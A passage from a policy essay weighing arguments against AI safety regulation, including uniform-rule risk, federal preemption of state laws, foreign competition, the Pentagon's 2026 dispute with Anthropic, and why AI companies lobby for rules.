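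These are good reasons not to let officials write detailed technical rules. They are weaker reasons to oppose laws that make companies report accidents or pay for harm, because officials can enforce those laws without knowing which safeguards work best. Governments can also hire experts, as Britain has done for its AI Security Institute.

### One mistaken rule for everyone

If a government imposes a bad safety rule, every company makes the same mistake, whereas a bad rule adopted by one company leaves its rivals free to do better and lets everyone compare the results. For example, if a law required a particular test, all developers might train their models to pass it and neglect dangers it didn't measure. This shared weakness could be more dangerous than several different ones.

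The regulatory-market design deals with this fairly well, because the government sets a goal and private regulators can try different methods. An expiry date, like the one in the June draft, would also force Congress to reconsider. But a private standard that every developer adopts could have the same flaw, so the planned Standards Authority would need to allow some variety too.

This objection counts most strongly against barring state laws, a measure that many opponents of regulation support. If Congress chose a bad policy, states could neither correct the mistake nor show that something else worked better. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren would have been uneasy about a central government that prevents smaller ones from experimenting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans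 and report incidents, died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

The industry's complaint about conflicting rules has some merit. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, pointed out at the December debate that some states require websites to verify users' ages while also restricting the information they would need to do it. A company can't fully obey laws that contradict each other, but when safety laws differ only in strictness, it can obey them all by following the strictest. Contradictions therefore justify overriding the particular provisions that conflict more than they justify overriding all state law on a subject.

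### Developers in other countries

American regulation might slow American companies while developers elsewhere catch up. If the public then uses a model from a less careful foreign developer, the law could make everyone less safe. This worry is reasonable for strict rules such as long reviews before release, especially when the American lead is only a few months. It is much weaker for a duty to report accidents, which hardly slows companies down.

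The United States can also require foreign companies to obey its laws if they want American customers, as the European Union does for its own market. This doesn't work on a developer that gives its model away and needs no customers, and private governance doesn't work any better. Gottheimer has proposed keeping openly released Chinese models off government devices, but that would protect only the government.

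### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments may also use their power over AI companies for purposes other than safety. Anthropic's terms barred the American military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human control. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. This threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

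The label went well beyond ending a contract, which any customer may do. The department could still fairly say that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to defend a country. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

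This is probably the year's best evidence for opponents of compulsion. The state tried to make Anthropic drop a safety rule that the company had set. Officials could have made a far more serious threat if they had had the power to block Anthropic's next model. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, models would be reviewed by the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

However, the government did all this without an AI safety law, using powers over purchasing and national security that it would still have if Congress never regulated AI. A well-written statute can even restrict officials. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary would have to state reasons and defend them at a hearing, and the developer could go to court. A provisional order would expire after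 45 days and a final one after 90.

These limits would help, but a close rival could overtake a company in 45 days. The Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses IVOs, so an administration could put pressure on a developer through its verifier. The dispute is therefore a strong reason not to give officials wide discretion over releases, but it gives little reason to oppose a reporting duty that applies equally to every company and that a court can enforce.

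### Why companies ask for rules

Some of the companies these laws would bind have asked for them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted compulsory national regulation (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Amodei called for compulsory testing in November. OpenAI and Amodei may have been admitting that a company can't be careful alone without falling behind its competitors, or acting as what Andreessen calls "bootleggers", who support regulation because they profit from it.

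The companies' economic incentives make the admission credible. Anthropic had just announced a delay that Amodei called costly, and a law could impose a similar cost on its rivals. Both companies also had reason to fear the restrictions that might follow a rival's next accident.

A national law would be worth a lot to a large developer if it also overrode stricter state laws. CCIA, a tech trade group that wants one national standard, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions and is mostly extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. A law that required only the tests a company already runs would cost that company almost nothing and might burden a competitor.

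AI companies and their leaders have also funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws. That donation is a reason to look at which bills OpenAI supports, though it was personal and doesn't prove that the company's call was insincere.

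Even a sincere company would probably ask for rules that are too weak. In the earlier example, an accident at any one of the four companies costs all of them money. A law written to suit them would solve their collective action problem but still leave 25 times as much risk as the public would choose. Companies' support for a rule is therefore good evidence that it is workable, but does little to show that it is strict enough.

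Trahan's revised bill would be a useful test of AI developers' motives, because those that backed it would be accepting federal duties while remaining subject to stricter laws in California and New York.
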